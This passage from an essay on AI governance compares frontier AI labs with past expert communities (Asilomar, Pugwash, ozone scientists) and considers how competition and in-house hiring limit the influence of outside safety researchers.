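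Labs may also need outside experts less than governments did. Haas mentions the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that organisations facing uncertainty tend to develop their own sources of information instead of turning to outsiders. Frontier labs have done this on a large scale by hiring safety researchers.

Above all, the labs are competing companies. The superpowers were rivals too, but there were only two of them and a treaty could bind both. The biologists at Asilomar competed for discoveries, but they had a common funder that could enforce the rules. Genentech, the company that turned their technique into an industry, was founded the following year. If a lab takes an outsider's advice to wait, no treaty or common funder keeps its competitors from going ahead. Researchers could follow the example of Pugwash by bringing the same argument to several labs and asking governments to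 make the result binding. The employees' letter of July 2026 was an attempt at something similar.

Many AI safety experts work for the companies whose decisions they want to change. In the Mediterranean, ecologists took jobs in governments that could regulate polluters, whereas a safety researcher who joins Anthropic is more like an ecologist who joins a chemical company. Such a researcher can still be honest, and cultural capture isn't inevitable. Haas cites company atmospheric scientists in the ozone dispute who stuck to their scientific beliefs against their employer's immediate economic interest. But outside scientists could check claims about the ozone layer by measuring it themselves, while AI labs hold much of the evidence about their own models.
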